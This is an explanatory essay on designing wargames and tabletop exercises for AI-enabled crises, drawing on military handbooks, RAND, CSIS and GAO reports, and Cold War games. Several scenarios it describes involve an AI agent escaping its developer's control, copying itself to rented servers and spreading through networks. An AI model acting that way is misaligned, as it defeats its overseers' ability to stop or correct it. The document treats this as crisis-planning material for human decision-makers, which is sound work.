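# Threat assumptions and objectives in wargames on AI-enabled crises

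## What is a wargame, and what must it assume about the threat?

A wargame is a structured exercise, without real forces, in which players' decisions change how a conflict or crisis unfolds. Armed forces use wargames to train officers and test plans, and businesses, emergency services and humanitarian organisations also run them. The modern form dates from Prussia in the 1820s. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), two officers, von Reiswitz and his son, wrote instructions for playing out tactical manoeuvres as a *Kriegsspiel*, or war game. The chief of the Prussian general staff introduced it to the army after a demonstration in 1824. Governments and research institutes now run games and exercises on crises that involve artificial intelligence (AI). In one, criminals turn an AI model into a hacking tool. In another, AI agents spread through the world's computer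 networks and nobody can stop them.

Before play begins, someone must decide the wargame's purpose and the threat its players will face. The threat assumption is what the game takes as given about who the adversary is, what it wants, what it can do and how visible its actions are. In a game about a cyberattack by a named state, for example, players do not have to work out who carried out the attack.

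There is no generally agreed definition of a wargame. The Ministry of Defence chose not to use an older NATO definition, which describes a simulation of a military operation under specific rules, because it leaves out the players. In the ministry's definition, events and the players' decisions shape each other. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* widens the subject from warfare to any kind of conflict or competition. It requires people to make decisions against some form of resistance and then respond to the consequences. The resistance can come from a live opponent, scarce resources, negotiation or poor information.

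### Wargames and tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, a group talks through a prepared crisis, often without an opposing team. The *tabletop exercise* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes staff who meet in a classroom to discuss their roles in an emergency while a facilitator presents a scenario and asks questions. The *CTEP Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, describes an informal, stress-free discussion that the facilitator keeps going with updates on the situation. In the simplest version described on FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* page, written for US emergency managers, the scenario stays constant.

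In a wargame, the players' decisions affect what happens next. If they close a port, supplies may run short or the adversary may move its attack elsewhere, and the players have to deal with the results. In an ordinary tabletop exercise, the next update would arrive as the organisers wrote it, regardless of the decision.

In practice, people disagree about what counts as a wargame. The Ministry of Defence quotes the political scientist Rex Brynen, who would reserve the word "game" for events with adversarial play and consequences over time. NATO Allied Command Transformation also accepts scripted events as a source of resistance, and it counts a facilitated discussion with no formal ruling on outcomes as the loosest type of wargame. Many exercises on AI crises fall between these two definitions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour sessions at the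 research organisation RAND in which a group acts as the US president's senior security advisers and the organisers have prepared the second turn in advance. RAND calls these tabletop exercises and has also called them games. The missing opponent matters more than the label, because a session in which nobody plays the adversary gives no evidence of how one would respond to the group's decisions. Such a session can still show what officials would want to know and what tools they lack.

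### Who plays, and who decides what happens

The sponsor is the organisation that commissions a game and will use its result. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) sets out American naval usage, in which Blue is one's own side, Red is the adversary and White is the control team that runs the game. People always play Blue. Red may have players of its own, or White may play Red's part. The meanings of the colours vary between countries. In the British handbook, white stands for diplomats, humanitarian bodies and international organisations. NATO Allied Command Transformation prefers to call a team "Country X" to avoid confusion.

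The scenario is the starting situation, roles, resources and later events that White presents to the players. It should also tell them their goals. A player objective, such as defeating a hostile country, is separate from the game objective, which is what the sponsor and designers want to learn, teach or produce by running the game. Players can achieve their objective without serving the game's. Weuve and colleagues describe players who win on the terms they were given but start a global war in the process, because the designers thought it too obvious to tell them to avoid one.

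Play usually goes in turns. White describes the situation, each side decides what to do, and White works out what follows and presents the new situation. Deciding what results from the players' moves is called adjudication. The Ministry of Defence distinguishes four methods:

- free adjudication, in which experts rule on their own judgement;
- rigid adjudication, in which fixed rules and data produce the result;
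- semi-rigid adjudication, in which an expert can overrule the result that the rules give;
- consensual adjudication, in which players and adjudicators agree on what would happen.

Rigid methods suit a tank battle because armies have records of range and loss. No such records exist for a kind of crisis that has never occurred, so White has to rely on judgement. White's experts' beliefs about AI then become part of the threat, whether or not the scenario mentions them.

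### Games that teach and games that answer a question

A wargame can give its players experience or give its sponsor information. NATO Allied Command Transformation calls the first learning through the players' decisions and the second learning from them. A game can do a little of both, but Francis McHugh advised designers to pick one as the primary purpose. The British ministry still quotes his 1966 manual for the US Naval War College.

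How much freedom Red should have depends on whether the game is for teaching or analysis. In a teaching game, White can hold Red back or script its attack so that players reach the intended lesson in time. If White does this in an analytical game, the sponsor may end up studying a response that White produced. The Ministry of Defence warns against games whose design leads inevitably to an answer somebody already had in mind.

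Analytical games differ in how often people play them. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, distinguish exploratory games, which examine a new problem, from games that designers intend to repeat many times so that they can draw inferences from the pattern. An experimental wargame also varies one feature on purpose so that researchers can measure its effect, which requires many plays. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, drew on 394 plays of one game by 1,090 players. A single run can show that a course of events is plausible, as the British handbook puts it, but not that it is probable.

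### The parts of a threat assumption

A threat assumption has five parts: who the adversary is, what it wants, what it can do, how visible its acts are, and how much time there is to respond. A designer can change any one of these without changing the others.

The US Naval War College varied the adversary's identity in a July 2017 game on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, with about 125 participants from companies and government. *Navy – Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2017) reports two days of play on the same design, with 33 planned attacks each day. The attacker was a state without nuclear weapons on the first day and an extremist group on the second. Afterwards, players marked which sectors had suffered an attack serious enough to count as a national security incident, and their answers differed significantly between the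 days. The nuclear sector fell from near the top of the list on the first day almost to the bottom on the second. The change of attacker may not explain this drop, because the nuclear attacks came late on the second day and a network fault had put the gaming software out of use. On both days, players most often named the size of the damage as what made an attack a national security matter, ahead of who had done it.

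The same game gave its two adversaries different aims. The state wanted resources that Blue had embargoed, and attacked civilians to weaken support for the embargo. The extremists wanted to get money and spread fear. Blue could in principle use an adversary's aims to work out what might make it stop, but players do not always do this. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, 2025) describes three games at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, in which senior experts played US cabinet-level officials after a destructive cyberattack. The players did not ask about the attacker's intent, and when staff raised it, most said that it made no difference. One participant did reason from intent, arguing that Russia had chosen an aggressive option short of world war because it did not want a war.

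An adversary's capabilities include what it could do next as well as what it has already done. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that AI will raise the strategic potential of cyber operations mainly by easing the shortage of experts that has been their main constraint. A designer who accepts this argument can plausibly give a small group the reach of a state's cyber force, while one who doubts it will limit such attacks to a few governments.

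Designers have long controlled what players can see. In the Royal Navy's anti-submarine games of 1942 to 1945, officers playing escort commanders looked at the board through a restrictive screen, and the umpires hid the U-boats' tracks. Cyber operations are opaque in more ways than a submarine. Booth and Reddie point out that a state often cannot tell what an adversary's tools are, where it has planted malicious software, or whether an intrusion is spying, preparation or the start of an attack. Attribution, establishing who or what carried out an attack, is therefore an assumption of its own. The Naval War College simply told its players who had attacked, and Schneider and colleagues concede that this was unrealistic. CSIS set a different level of certainty in each of its games:

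| Attacker in the CSIS game | Attack | Deaths | Certainty about the attacker | How players leaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Winter blackout of the power grid | A few, indirect | Very low | Split over acting before confirmation |
| China | Poisoned water supply in Chicago | More than in the Russia game | Low | A measured cyber reply, with most attention on Taiwan |
| Iran | Breach of the Hoover Dam | Thousands | High | Immediate calls for military strikes |

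The last two columns do not establish that greater certainty leads to the use of force, because the number of deaths rose alongside certainty and Iran is a weaker opponent than Russia or China. Harding acknowledges this difficulty and would like to run more games that isolate each factor.

The designer of a scenario decides its timing, including how soon another attack may come, how long investigators need to name a culprit and how quickly Blue's own options become available. In the CSIS game about Russia, participants in the cyber roles told their colleagues that an operation against Russian infrastructure would take weeks to prepare. If the scenario had given them an operation they could use that afternoon, the group would have faced a different choice, even though the enemy and the damage were the same.

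### Four kinds of AI-enabled crisis

AI can enter a crisis in four ways, and each calls for a different threat assumption.

States may use military AI against each other in weapons, in cyber operations or in the systems that advise commanders. The adversary in this case is still a government with interests and something to lose. The new assumptions are about how fast its AI tools act, how reliable they are, and whether its leaders fully control them.

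People may also attack with AI that anyone can obtain. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which criminals exploit a fictional government-backed AI model to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026), a later report in RAND's series, presents a biological version. An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons. Because the first release was accidental, the adversaries are mostly those who might attack next.

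A rival's sudden capability gain may involve no attack, leaving players with no damage to repair or culprit to find. The scenario might open with an intelligence report that another country has built an AI system far ahead of everyone else's. Players then have to judge whether the report is true, how long the lead will last and what the rival intends to do with it. How serious the threat is depends largely on those judgments.

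Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its operators' control and cannot readily be stopped. In the RAND exercise that Smith and colleagues report, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in game time, investigators trace it to uncontrolled AI agents that have no known motive and are spreading worldwide and taking over factories. Until then, the players cannot tell whether they face a conflict between states, a terrorist attack or something else, so a single scenario can change from one kind of crisis to another.

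In all of these, people make the decisions. Researchers also run simulated crises in which AI models are the players, but these belong in a separate category, even when the subject is nuclear war. NATO Allied Command Transformation classes a run with automated decision-makers as simulation-assisted analysis and reserves the word "wargame" for events with human players. Panda and Reddie object that models playing against one another produce data on models and little evidence of how human leaders would behave. They do not object to White using AI to draft scenarios or sort notes after play.

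### One blackout, several decisions

An invented wargame shows how much can depend on one assumption. The Blue team plays the national cabinet. On a January morning, the power fails across a region of ten million people, and hospitals have generator fuel for three days. Engineers establish that the grid's control software shut the system down on command, but they do not know who or what gave the command.

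The hospitals have three days of fuel whoever the culprit is, but the cabinet's decision depends on whom White names. If a rival state's armed forces did it, the cabinet must decide how hard to hit back and how to discourage a second strike without starting a war. If a criminal gang did it with a commercial AI model, the cabinet needs police work, help from the company that runs the model, and perhaps the cooperation of the state it would otherwise be threatening. If an AI agent did it after escaping its developer's control, there may be nobody to deter, and the cabinet must decide which networks and data centres to shut down and consider what harm the shutdown will do. If White keeps the culprit unknown, the cabinet must decide whether to act before it finds out.

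Participants in RAND's loss-of-control exercise faced the same problem before they learned the cause of the attack. Smith and colleagues found that the responses participants favoured for different culprits were incompatible. Participants thought an attack by China called for rapid military moves to forestall Chinese action around Taiwan, while an attack by a rogue AI agent called for rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They voiced these opinions in discussion, and no group played the crisis through with a different culprit. Participants did identify some steps they would take whoever was responsible: strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

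## Who sets a wargame's objectives, and how do they become a scenario?

The sponsor sets a wargame's objectives, usually after some negotiation with the designers. The designers then write a scenario that makes players face the decisions the sponsor wants to learn about. British and American military handbooks broadly agree on this order, but some sponsors arrive with the scenario and the adversary already chosen.

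### Questions for the sponsor

CNA, a nonprofit organisation that runs a research centre for the US Navy, gives prospective sponsors a short questionnaire. CNA's *So You Want to Sponsor a Wargame* begins with the desired outcome, meaning what the sponsor's organisation should be able to do after the game. There are five choices:

- introduce players to a new concept;
- explore an idea at an early stage;
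- refine a concept through repeated games;
- model a process that depends on people's decisions;
- educate the players.

Sponsors have to pick one, or at least rank them, because the design depends on which matters most.

Next, CNA asks for three to five short objectives in order of priority. These describe what the sponsor wants to have at the end, and they have to suit the outcome. If the outcome is to model a process, for example, the main objective should not be to make a whole armed service aware of a new concept. CNA's wording is confusing because the same question also covers the players' objective, which the designers need written down separately.

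The last question covers limits on the game, including what it must, cannot and should do. These limits include the budget, deadline and security classification, as well as any specific scenario and the expected adversary. A sponsor can therefore decide the threat on the form before anyone starts designing the game. For example, a ministry that names a hostile state as the expected adversary excludes criminal gangs and runaway AI systems, perhaps without considering either.

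If a sponsor requires a particular scenario, the designers have to build the game around it. *War Gamers' Handbook* (Burns, DellaVolpe and colleagues), the US Naval War College's guide for its own staff, calls this a "front-end scenario". If the sponsor's problem does not depend on a particular scenario, the designers create the game first and then choose a "back-end scenario" to suit it.

There can be good reasons to use a front-end scenario. For example, a headquarters responsible for one region has to plan for that region. Reese (2026), in *Wargaming for Improved Acquisition*, describes two games built around the duties of two commands in one US armed service. The games showed how much the service's ability to sustain a long war depended on each command. Reese thinks a larger and more abstract game would probably not have shown this. A front-end scenario is riskier when the sponsor does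 not know what kind of crisis to expect, as is often the case with AI.

The Ministry of Defence makes the scenario the sixth of eleven steps in designing an analytical game. Before that, the designers settle the aim, how the sponsor will use the results, what to analyse, how to examine it and what data to collect. Soon afterwards they list their assumptions. In a training game, they decide how they want the game to affect the players before they write the scenario.

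### Objectives that a game can meet

Weuve and colleagues call an objective gameable if a wargame can realistically meet it. In *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (War on the Rocks, 2016), the RAND analyst Elizabeth Bartels advises sponsors to use another method if the answer they want is a number. Games suit problems that depend on people's decisions, especially early on, when nobody is sure what the problem is. By this standard, a game can help a government find out whom ministers would call if a developer reported that an AI system had escaped its control, but it cannot establish how likely such an escape is.

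Some objectives can be achieved only with certain audiences. Weuve and colleagues give the example of a game intended to win support for a military doctrine. It might succeed in a service that respects wargames and is undecided, but fail in one already committed to another doctrine. Whether a game can achieve such an objective is partly a political judgement.

Sponsors may also have objectives they cannot state openly. A ministry might say it wants to test its crisis plan when it also wants evidence for a larger budget. Weuve and colleagues advise designers to be aware of hidden objectives, because these affect the stated ones. A hidden objective does not always harm a game, but it does when it determines what the players can do or which results reach the final report.

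Even an honest sponsor may describe the wrong problem. Burns and colleagues warn that sponsors sometimes report symptoms, or have moved on to solutions before exploring what is wrong. The Naval War College therefore spends the first six to eight weeks of a typical nine-month project on the request itself. Its staff interview the sponsor, exchange emails and read what others have written on the subject. They then write four kinds of statement, each derived from the one before. The handbook's own examples run roughly as follows:

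- **Problem:** nobody has fully explored how a new concept would fit into naval operations when fighting is intense and command links are damaged.
- **Purpose:** explore what this would mean for the commander's effectiveness.
- **Objective:** identify the strengths and weaknesses of a particular command structure.
- **Research question:** which command structure do players prefer, and why?

The research question is much narrower than the problem. Players' preferences are some evidence about a command structure, but they do not show that a fleet would fight better under it. A sponsor who agreed to the problem statement but reads only the findings could easily miss the difference.

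### From a broad issue to essential questions

The US Naval Postgraduate School teaches a method for breaking down a sponsor's request. In *Basic Analytic Wargaming Course*, Appleget recommends three rounds of discussion. In the first, the team makes sure it understands the problem. In the second, it restates the problem in plain words and checks the sponsor's assumptions. In the third, it agrees with the sponsor on what the game will cover, and both sides sign the result.

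The team also checks the request for "and", "or", commas and slashes, because each may join two questions that need different answers. In one of Appleget's examples, the request is for ways a special operations command can work with allies and other US agencies to gain advantages in the Philippines and the South China Sea, while also deterring a major war or preparing to dominate one. The team divides this into four key issues: who the partners are, what legal authorities apply, how command and communications should change, and whether indirect methods would make war more or less likely. It keeps dividing each issue until it reaches questions it cannot split further, which Appleget calls essential questions.

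The data-collection plan sets out what the game must record to answer these questions. Without a plan, observers tend to write down whatever seems interesting, and the analysts find out too late that nobody noted why a player rejected an option. The Air Force Wargaming Institute's *The Structure of Wargaming* recommends that, before the team builds anything, the designers ask whether the game, if it ran exactly as planned, could produce findings that respond to the sponsor's problem.

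A question can also contain a threat assumption. Appleget quotes the question behind Unified Quest 2005, a large US military game, which was how well forces planned for 2015 could defeat "adaptive, networked adversaries" that had catastrophic weapons and a strategy of long, irregular war. Because the sponsor had put this adversary into the question, players could show how it might be beaten but not whether the United States should expect a different one. Appleget also says that a game can measure something only if the scenario, data, methods, players and assumptions leave enough room for it to perform well or badly.

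Objectives also determine how White works out results. Global 21, a game for the US Pacific Fleet with more than 700 participants, needed accurate combat outcomes to meet its objectives, so the Naval War College added detailed computer simulations. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk report in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* that these fit poorly with turn-based play. The college also tried an AI system that searched the game's data for findings on each objective and research question. Analysts kept its findings separate from their own, then compared the two. Compton and colleagues say that such tools can struggle to recognise which player decisions matter, so even a good list of questions does not replace people who watched the game.

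### Writing the scenario

Weuve and colleagues want a scenario to set out the starting situation, the players' resources and goals, and who answers to whom. The starting situation includes political limits and intentions as well as events. The goals, or victory conditions, describe the end state players should aim for, and can be absolute or relative. In some hobby games about the Second World War, for instance, the German player "wins" if Berlin holds out until October 1945, several months longer than it actually did.

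At the Naval War College, a representative of the Office of Naval Intelligence leads the scenario work and prepares the material on the adversary. This makes sense when the adversary is a foreign navy, because intelligence officers study foreign navies. If the adversary is an AI system that has escaped its developer, the developer and outside researchers are more likely to have the relevant knowledge, and they may disagree about what the system could do.

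A designer who starts from a decision has to work backwards to the events that would lead to it. If the sponsor wants to know whether ministers would shut down a large data centre, for example, then in the scenario something in the data centre must be doing serious harm, milder remedies must have failed, and ministers must believe they have the power to act. The designer then has to explain how each of these conditions arose, tracing the causes back until the story reaches a situation the players will recognise.

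Every step backwards adds an assumption. If a scenario needs five independent events and each has an even chance, the chance that all five happen is about 3 per cent. Extra detail can make a story feel more real while making it less likely. Burns and colleagues want scenarios plausible enough for players to accept their roles, with no more detail than the objectives require.

Credibility and relevance can therefore conflict. A scenario close to a past cyberattack is easy to believe, but it may never bring players to the new decision that AI creates. A scenario that does may depend on events that players refuse to accept, and they may spend the day arguing with the White cell. Which matters more depends on how the sponsor will use the result. An unlikely scenario can still show that no official has the legal power to shut down a data centre, but it cannot justify spending more on that threat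 than on a more likely one.

The designer also has to decide which events result from someone's choice. Weuve and colleagues distinguish acts of volition from acts of nature, following *Toward a Calculus of Scenarios*, a 1983 RAND study by Carl Builder. In a play, an actor pulling a trigger is an act of volition, and the gun failing to fire is an act of nature. They add that what looks like an act of nature to the players may be a deliberate choice by White. A runaway AI agent could go in either category, so the designer's choice settles a disputed question about AI before the game starts. If someone plays the agent and gives it aims, Blue can try to bargain with it or trick it. If White treats its spread like a flood, Blue can only contain it.

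### How the design goes wrong

Weuve and colleagues call a game healthy if it meets its objectives, provided those objectives were suited to a game. The test is deliberately narrow, and they accept that a healthy game can still do harm. They list the ways each part of a wargame can fail. Three of these failures are especially serious for games about AI crises, because there is so little experience to check the results against.

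One problem is a preordained outcome, which the designers may or may not have intended. A warning sign is that the game stops working when players try to win. Robert Rubel of the Naval War College, in an essay that Weuve and colleagues reprint, describes how a sponsor can arrange this on purpose by having the planning and evaluation done in advance and then inviting hand-picked participants to discuss the results. The "game" is then reported to have demonstrated something, although nothing happened in it. Rubel suggests checking whether the report describes events, such as plans and losses, or only what people said.

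A sponsor can have a preferred answer and still get a useful game. The Ministry of Defence describes how FMC Corporation, an American maker of armoured vehicles, used a wargame to assess a merger with part of General Dynamics. The players concluded that a different partner would be better. The head of the company disagreed and repeatedly told them to think again, so they replayed the game several times with different basic assumptions. The answer stayed the same, and the head eventually accepted it. The replays made the result more convincing because the changed assumptions could have overturned it. If the team had instead stopped at the first version that pleased the head, the outcome would have been preordained.

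Unstated victory conditions cause a different failure, in which players win on paper but start a global war. Weuve and colleagues find this most common when people play roles above their real rank, because they concentrate on the tactical problems they know. Stating every condition could prevent this, but in an analytical game it can also dictate the behavior the sponsor wants to study. If White tells the players to avoid war above all else, the sponsor cannot treat their restraint as evidence of how leaders behave.

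Scenarios can also restrict players' options in ways that the objectives do not require. A game to compare military plans may legitimately leave out diplomacy, even though diplomats would normally act first, but the analyst must then remember that players who chose force had few other options. In a game about an AI-assisted cyberattack, players might retaliate because they have cards for retaliation, sanctions and public warnings but none for asking the AI's developer to cut off the attacker's account.

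Time limits and old data cause problems that are harder to notice. Most military games must end on a fixed date, so the White cell often skips ahead to reach the next phase. Rubel points out that each jump assumes decisions the players never made. For example, a scenario that moves from day one of an AI outbreak to day seven assumes that nobody disconnected the affected servers on day three.

Rubel also recalls a student game in which Blue's air commanders kept complaining about their results. The simulation gave their aircraft only 25 per cent effectiveness at night, because that part of the program dated from before pilots had night-vision equipment. The players knew enough about aircraft to notice the problem, but officials in an AI game may not notice if the scenario's account of what AI systems can do is two years out of date.

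### How the system works in the US Defense Department

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Defense Department's analytical wargames in *Defense Analysis* (2023). The office that wants a game generally pays for it. That office can run the game itself, ask a body such as the Naval War College to run it, or hire a federally funded research centre or a contractor. It receives the report and can use the results as it likes. No single office oversees wargames across the department. Officials told GAO that one game should never be the justification for a major decision.

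Demand for wargames exceeds supply. The Naval War College said it could meet about 40 per cent of requests, and eight of the eleven US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations, said they lacked the resources for the games they needed. Some offices turn to outside organisations when they cannot run games themselves.

Both in-house and outside teams can be biased. Officials and contractors told GAO that a team might design a game with a foregone conclusion or skew it with unrealistic assumptions. In-house staff may want to spare their superiors embarrassment, and a contractor may want the next contract. One command suspected that an aerospace company had used a wargame to promote systems it was selling. However, federally funded research centres can refuse work that would compromise their objectivity, and the Naval War College says it can resist pressure because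 its staff are outside the sponsor's chain of command. These claims come mostly from the organisations themselves. GAO found that the department had not assessed the risks.

It is also hard to learn from earlier games. Defense Department organisations keep their data in separate systems, and most sponsors are not required to send reports to the central repository. Some officials in the armed services did not know it existed. War on the Rocks' *Is the Department of Defense Making Enough Progress in Wargaming?* (2021) had already argued that the quality of scenarios and adversary players varied widely and that the department rarely evaluated either. A sponsor may have no reliable way to find out whether others have tried a different adversary.

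The department agreed with all ten of GAO's recommendations, but GAO lists only three as complete and the other seven as open. The Navy, Air Force and Space Force have set standards for the education of their wargaming staff, and the Navy has also arranged intelligence support for portraying Red. As of December 2025, the department had given GAO no update on its promised assessment of who runs wargames, on a common approach to sharing data or on a calendar of planned games. The Army and Marine Corps had not reported progress on standards for their own staff, including those who play Red. Better training should help, but none of the completed changes makes anyone outside the sponsor's office responsible for checking a game's threat assumptions.

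### A ministry asks, "Are we ready for an AI crisis?"

For example, an interior ministry might ask a wargaming team, "Are we ready for an AI crisis?" The team would first need the ministry to specify who "we" are, what "ready" means and which kind of crisis it has in mind. Even then, a game could not produce a simple yes or no.

In the first meeting, the team asks what the ministry will do with the result. Officials must revise the national emergency plan by the end of the year, and the current plan covers floods and ordinary cyberattacks. From CNA's list, the ministry chooses to model a process, in this case how the government gets from the first warning to an order to act. It also wants to raise awareness across government, but agrees to do that in a separate briefing. It has money for one day of play.

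The team asks about hidden objectives too. One official admits that the minister would like new emergency powers and hopes that the game will help to make the case. The team keeps the question of legal powers but asks an independent lawyer to list the existing ones before anybody writes the scenario. Players will be able to use any power on the list. The team and the ministry then agree on three objectives:

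| Objective, in order of priority | Essential questions | What observers record |
|---|---|---|
| Find where the decision to act stalls | Who first proposes cutting off a computer service? Who believes they can sign the order? What are they waiting for? | The time of each proposal, order and refusal, and the reason given |
| Find what officials need to know and cannot get | What do they ask the AI developer? Whom do they ask if it cannot answer? | Every request for information, and the reply |
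| Find which legal powers are missing | Which power does each order rely on? Does the lawyer agree that it applies? | Written orders, each with its legal basis |

A weakness of the second objective is that a missing answer may reflect White's ignorance, since White decides during play what the developer can tell the ministry. The team plans to show real developers the list of requests after the game and ask which ones they could have answered, and how quickly.

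Two designers now propose rival scenarios. Both begin with card payments failing across the country, and both give the players the same staff, money and legal powers.

| | Hostile state | Runaway AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What players know at the start | Intelligence services have named a state that is using AI tools to attack the payment system | A developer has reported that one of its AI agents copied itself to rented servers in several countries and is interfering with payments |
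| Player objective | Restore payments and prevent further attacks without armed conflict | Restore payments and stop the agent while keeping essential services running |
| Who decides the threat's next move | A Red team that wants the government to drop its sanctions | White, on the advice of technical experts |

The hostile-state scenario would show how the ministry copes with an opponent who reacts. Red might pause its attack when the government offers talks, or switch to hospitals when the banks recover. But the players know the culprit from the start, so the game cannot show how long the ministry would wait for proof, and any decision time it measures will be too short for a real attack from an unknown source. Diplomats and the armed forces may also take over the discussion, leaving the interior ministry's own powers untested. The game would not test what officials would do if there were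 nobody to threaten or negotiate with.

In the runaway-agent scenario, the ministry has to deal with the developer, the server owners and foreign governments whose help it needs, so it would probably learn more about the powers it lacks. It would not learn how an intelligent enemy might exploit a shutdown, because nobody plays that enemy. It also would not learn whether a shutdown would stop the agent, because White decides whether the agent stops or spreads. And because the developer calls with an explanation, the game cannot show whether officials would have recognised a loss of control by themselves.

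If the ministry had written "expected adversary: hostile state" on the first form, the team would never have considered the second scenario. It could then have reported that the government was ready for an AI crisis after testing only one kind of attack by a known enemy. The Ministry of Defence separates two checks that would help here. After a game, the wargame team assesses whether the game met its objectives, and the sponsor leads the assessment of whether those were the right objectives.

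If it has only one day, the interior ministry could split its players into two groups and give both the same opening, in which payments fail and the cause is unknown. After lunch, White would tell one group that the hostile state caused the failure and the other that the runaway agent did. The ministry would see in the morning what officials do before they have an explanation, and in the afternoon which of those early decisions they regret under each cause. Each group would have less time for its own crisis. With only one group per cause, differences between the groups could also come from the players themselves.

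## What did Cold War games assume, and how did their format outlast the Cold War?

Most Cold War wargames set the United States against a government that everyone involved already regarded as an enemy. Their designers agreed less about other matters, including whether players should follow fixed rules or use their own judgement. After the Soviet Union collapsed, RAND developed an exercise about nuclear crises elsewhere in the world, and by 1995 RAND was using the same steps in exercises about attacks on computer networks.

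### Two RAND games about the same conflict

In the mid-1950s, RAND's mathematicians and its social scientists each built a game about the US-Soviet rivalry, and both groups called theirs the Cold War Game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) reconstructs the two games from RAND's archives.

The mathematicians hoped to test Cold War strategies scientifically. Over two weeks, their players managed nineteen countries, each with a simple economy of five commodities. Players could trade, form alliances, sabotage one another, try to overthrow governments and fight with conventional or atomic weapons. Fixed rules determined the results, so that a country hit by a hydrogen bomb, for example, lost 30 to 60 per cent of its capital and 15 to 40 per cent of its population. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, wanted political experts to help build the model but not to use their intuition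 once play began. He compared a player to an analogue computer, which takes in information and produces decisions.

Players of this game were quick to use nuclear weapons. In one early round, the United States and the Soviet Union began by using hydrogen bombs, and a third player, representing an invented Middle East, then occupied both countries. The final round covered about two years of game time and ended when atomic war broke out.

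RAND's social scientists thought it absurd to leave culture, psychology and emotion out of international politics. Hans Speier, Herbert Goldhamer and two colleagues designed their own game, which RAND played four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Regional specialists played the American, Soviet and West European governments, and three senior US diplomats joined them for the last round. Teams could attempt anything their governments might plausibly do. They sent their moves secretly to referees, who could leak part of a move to the other side or pass on false information. A "Committee on Nature" added events no government controlled, such as a famine or the death of a leader. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the four rounds.

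The two groups had made different assumptions about the threat. The mathematicians let players see one another's boards and set a known penalty for nuclear war. The social scientists hid the moves and let referees decide the consequences. Their Soviet team had to do what it believed Moscow would do, while the American team could try any strategy, even one that no president could have persuaded voters to accept. This suited a game for testing American strategies, but the test depended on how well the specialists understood the Soviet government.

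Emery argues that the social scientists' players showed restraint because the game's realism made them feel responsible for what might follow. W. P. Davison, who later wrote about the game, recalled that people who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised. The explanation is plausible, but comparing the two games cannot confirm it, because they also differed in players, rules, pace and secrecy. In at least one round, the Soviet team chose a "peaceful" foreign policy while it modernised its forces, which gave the Americans little reason to fire any weapons. Emery also concedes that the mathematicians' players may have been pushing the limits of a game they did not take seriously.

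The social scientists' design spread furthest. In 1958 the State Department began considering it for training diplomats, and Davison took it to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Emery cites a study by the political scientist Reid Pauly of 26 games from 1958 to 1972, in which players used nuclear weapons only twice. The results of RAND's four rounds were therefore not due to chance, although games with the same design may produce similar results because of it.

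### Three crises in Europe

In the early 1960s, RAND ran three more games without prescribed moves, this time for the Air Force. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) lists three objectives: to find out what limits national leaders in a crisis, to see whether different crises follow a common pattern, and to work out what forces the United States would need. The games were set in northern, central and southern Europe between 1966 and 1969, then the near future.

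In each game, Red was the Soviet Union and had the military advantage in the area. Both superpowers could still do unacceptable damage after absorbing a nuclear first strike. In the northern and central games, Red took territory by force or tried to change the legal status of Berlin. In the southern game, it exploited a crisis between two smaller countries.

All three crises escalated in much the same way. Blue demanded a return to the pre-crisis situation before it would negotiate. It began with small military steps, which Red matched or nearly matched. Blue then decided that further small steps were useless and took a much larger one. Red wanted only minor political gains, but by matching Blue it took risks out of proportion to those gains.

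Averch and Lavin doubted that the Soviet Union would behave like this. They knew of no crisis in which it had persisted as long as Red did. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, for instance, matching every American move might have meant putting pressure on Berlin.

The design also made it hard to calm a crisis. The teams could communicate only through formal notes and a hotline, both of which passed through the White cell (RAND called it Control). No ambassador could sound out the other side in private. A note without a military move tended to look weak, and a team that waited often lost options it wanted to keep. In the southern game, White told Blue that an important smaller country had not answered a diplomatic message, and told Red that the same country was wavering. When Red then signalled that it would accept Blue's terms, White changed the smaller country's position so that the exercise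 could continue, and the crisis escalated when it might have ended.

Averch and Lavin proposed that planners use such games to decide what forces to buy. Political leaders in all three games had wanted to move troops and supplies into the crisis area very quickly, which suggested storing heavy equipment there in advance. Averch and Lavin said planners had barely begun to explore using games this way, and they did not describe any decision that followed from the games. RAND staff were disputing the value of crisis games that same year.

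### Vietnam: Red plays to win, Blue plays not to lose

The Pentagon ran its Sigma games on Vietnam from 1962 to 1967, while the United States was deciding how far to enter the war and then fighting it. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, write that the games were meant to explore how politics, economics and diplomacy would affect American military options. The players included President Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force. Some games had more junior players. The Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma II-65 Final Report* describes a week-long game in July 1965 played by officers from lieutenant colonel to major general and civilians of similar rank.

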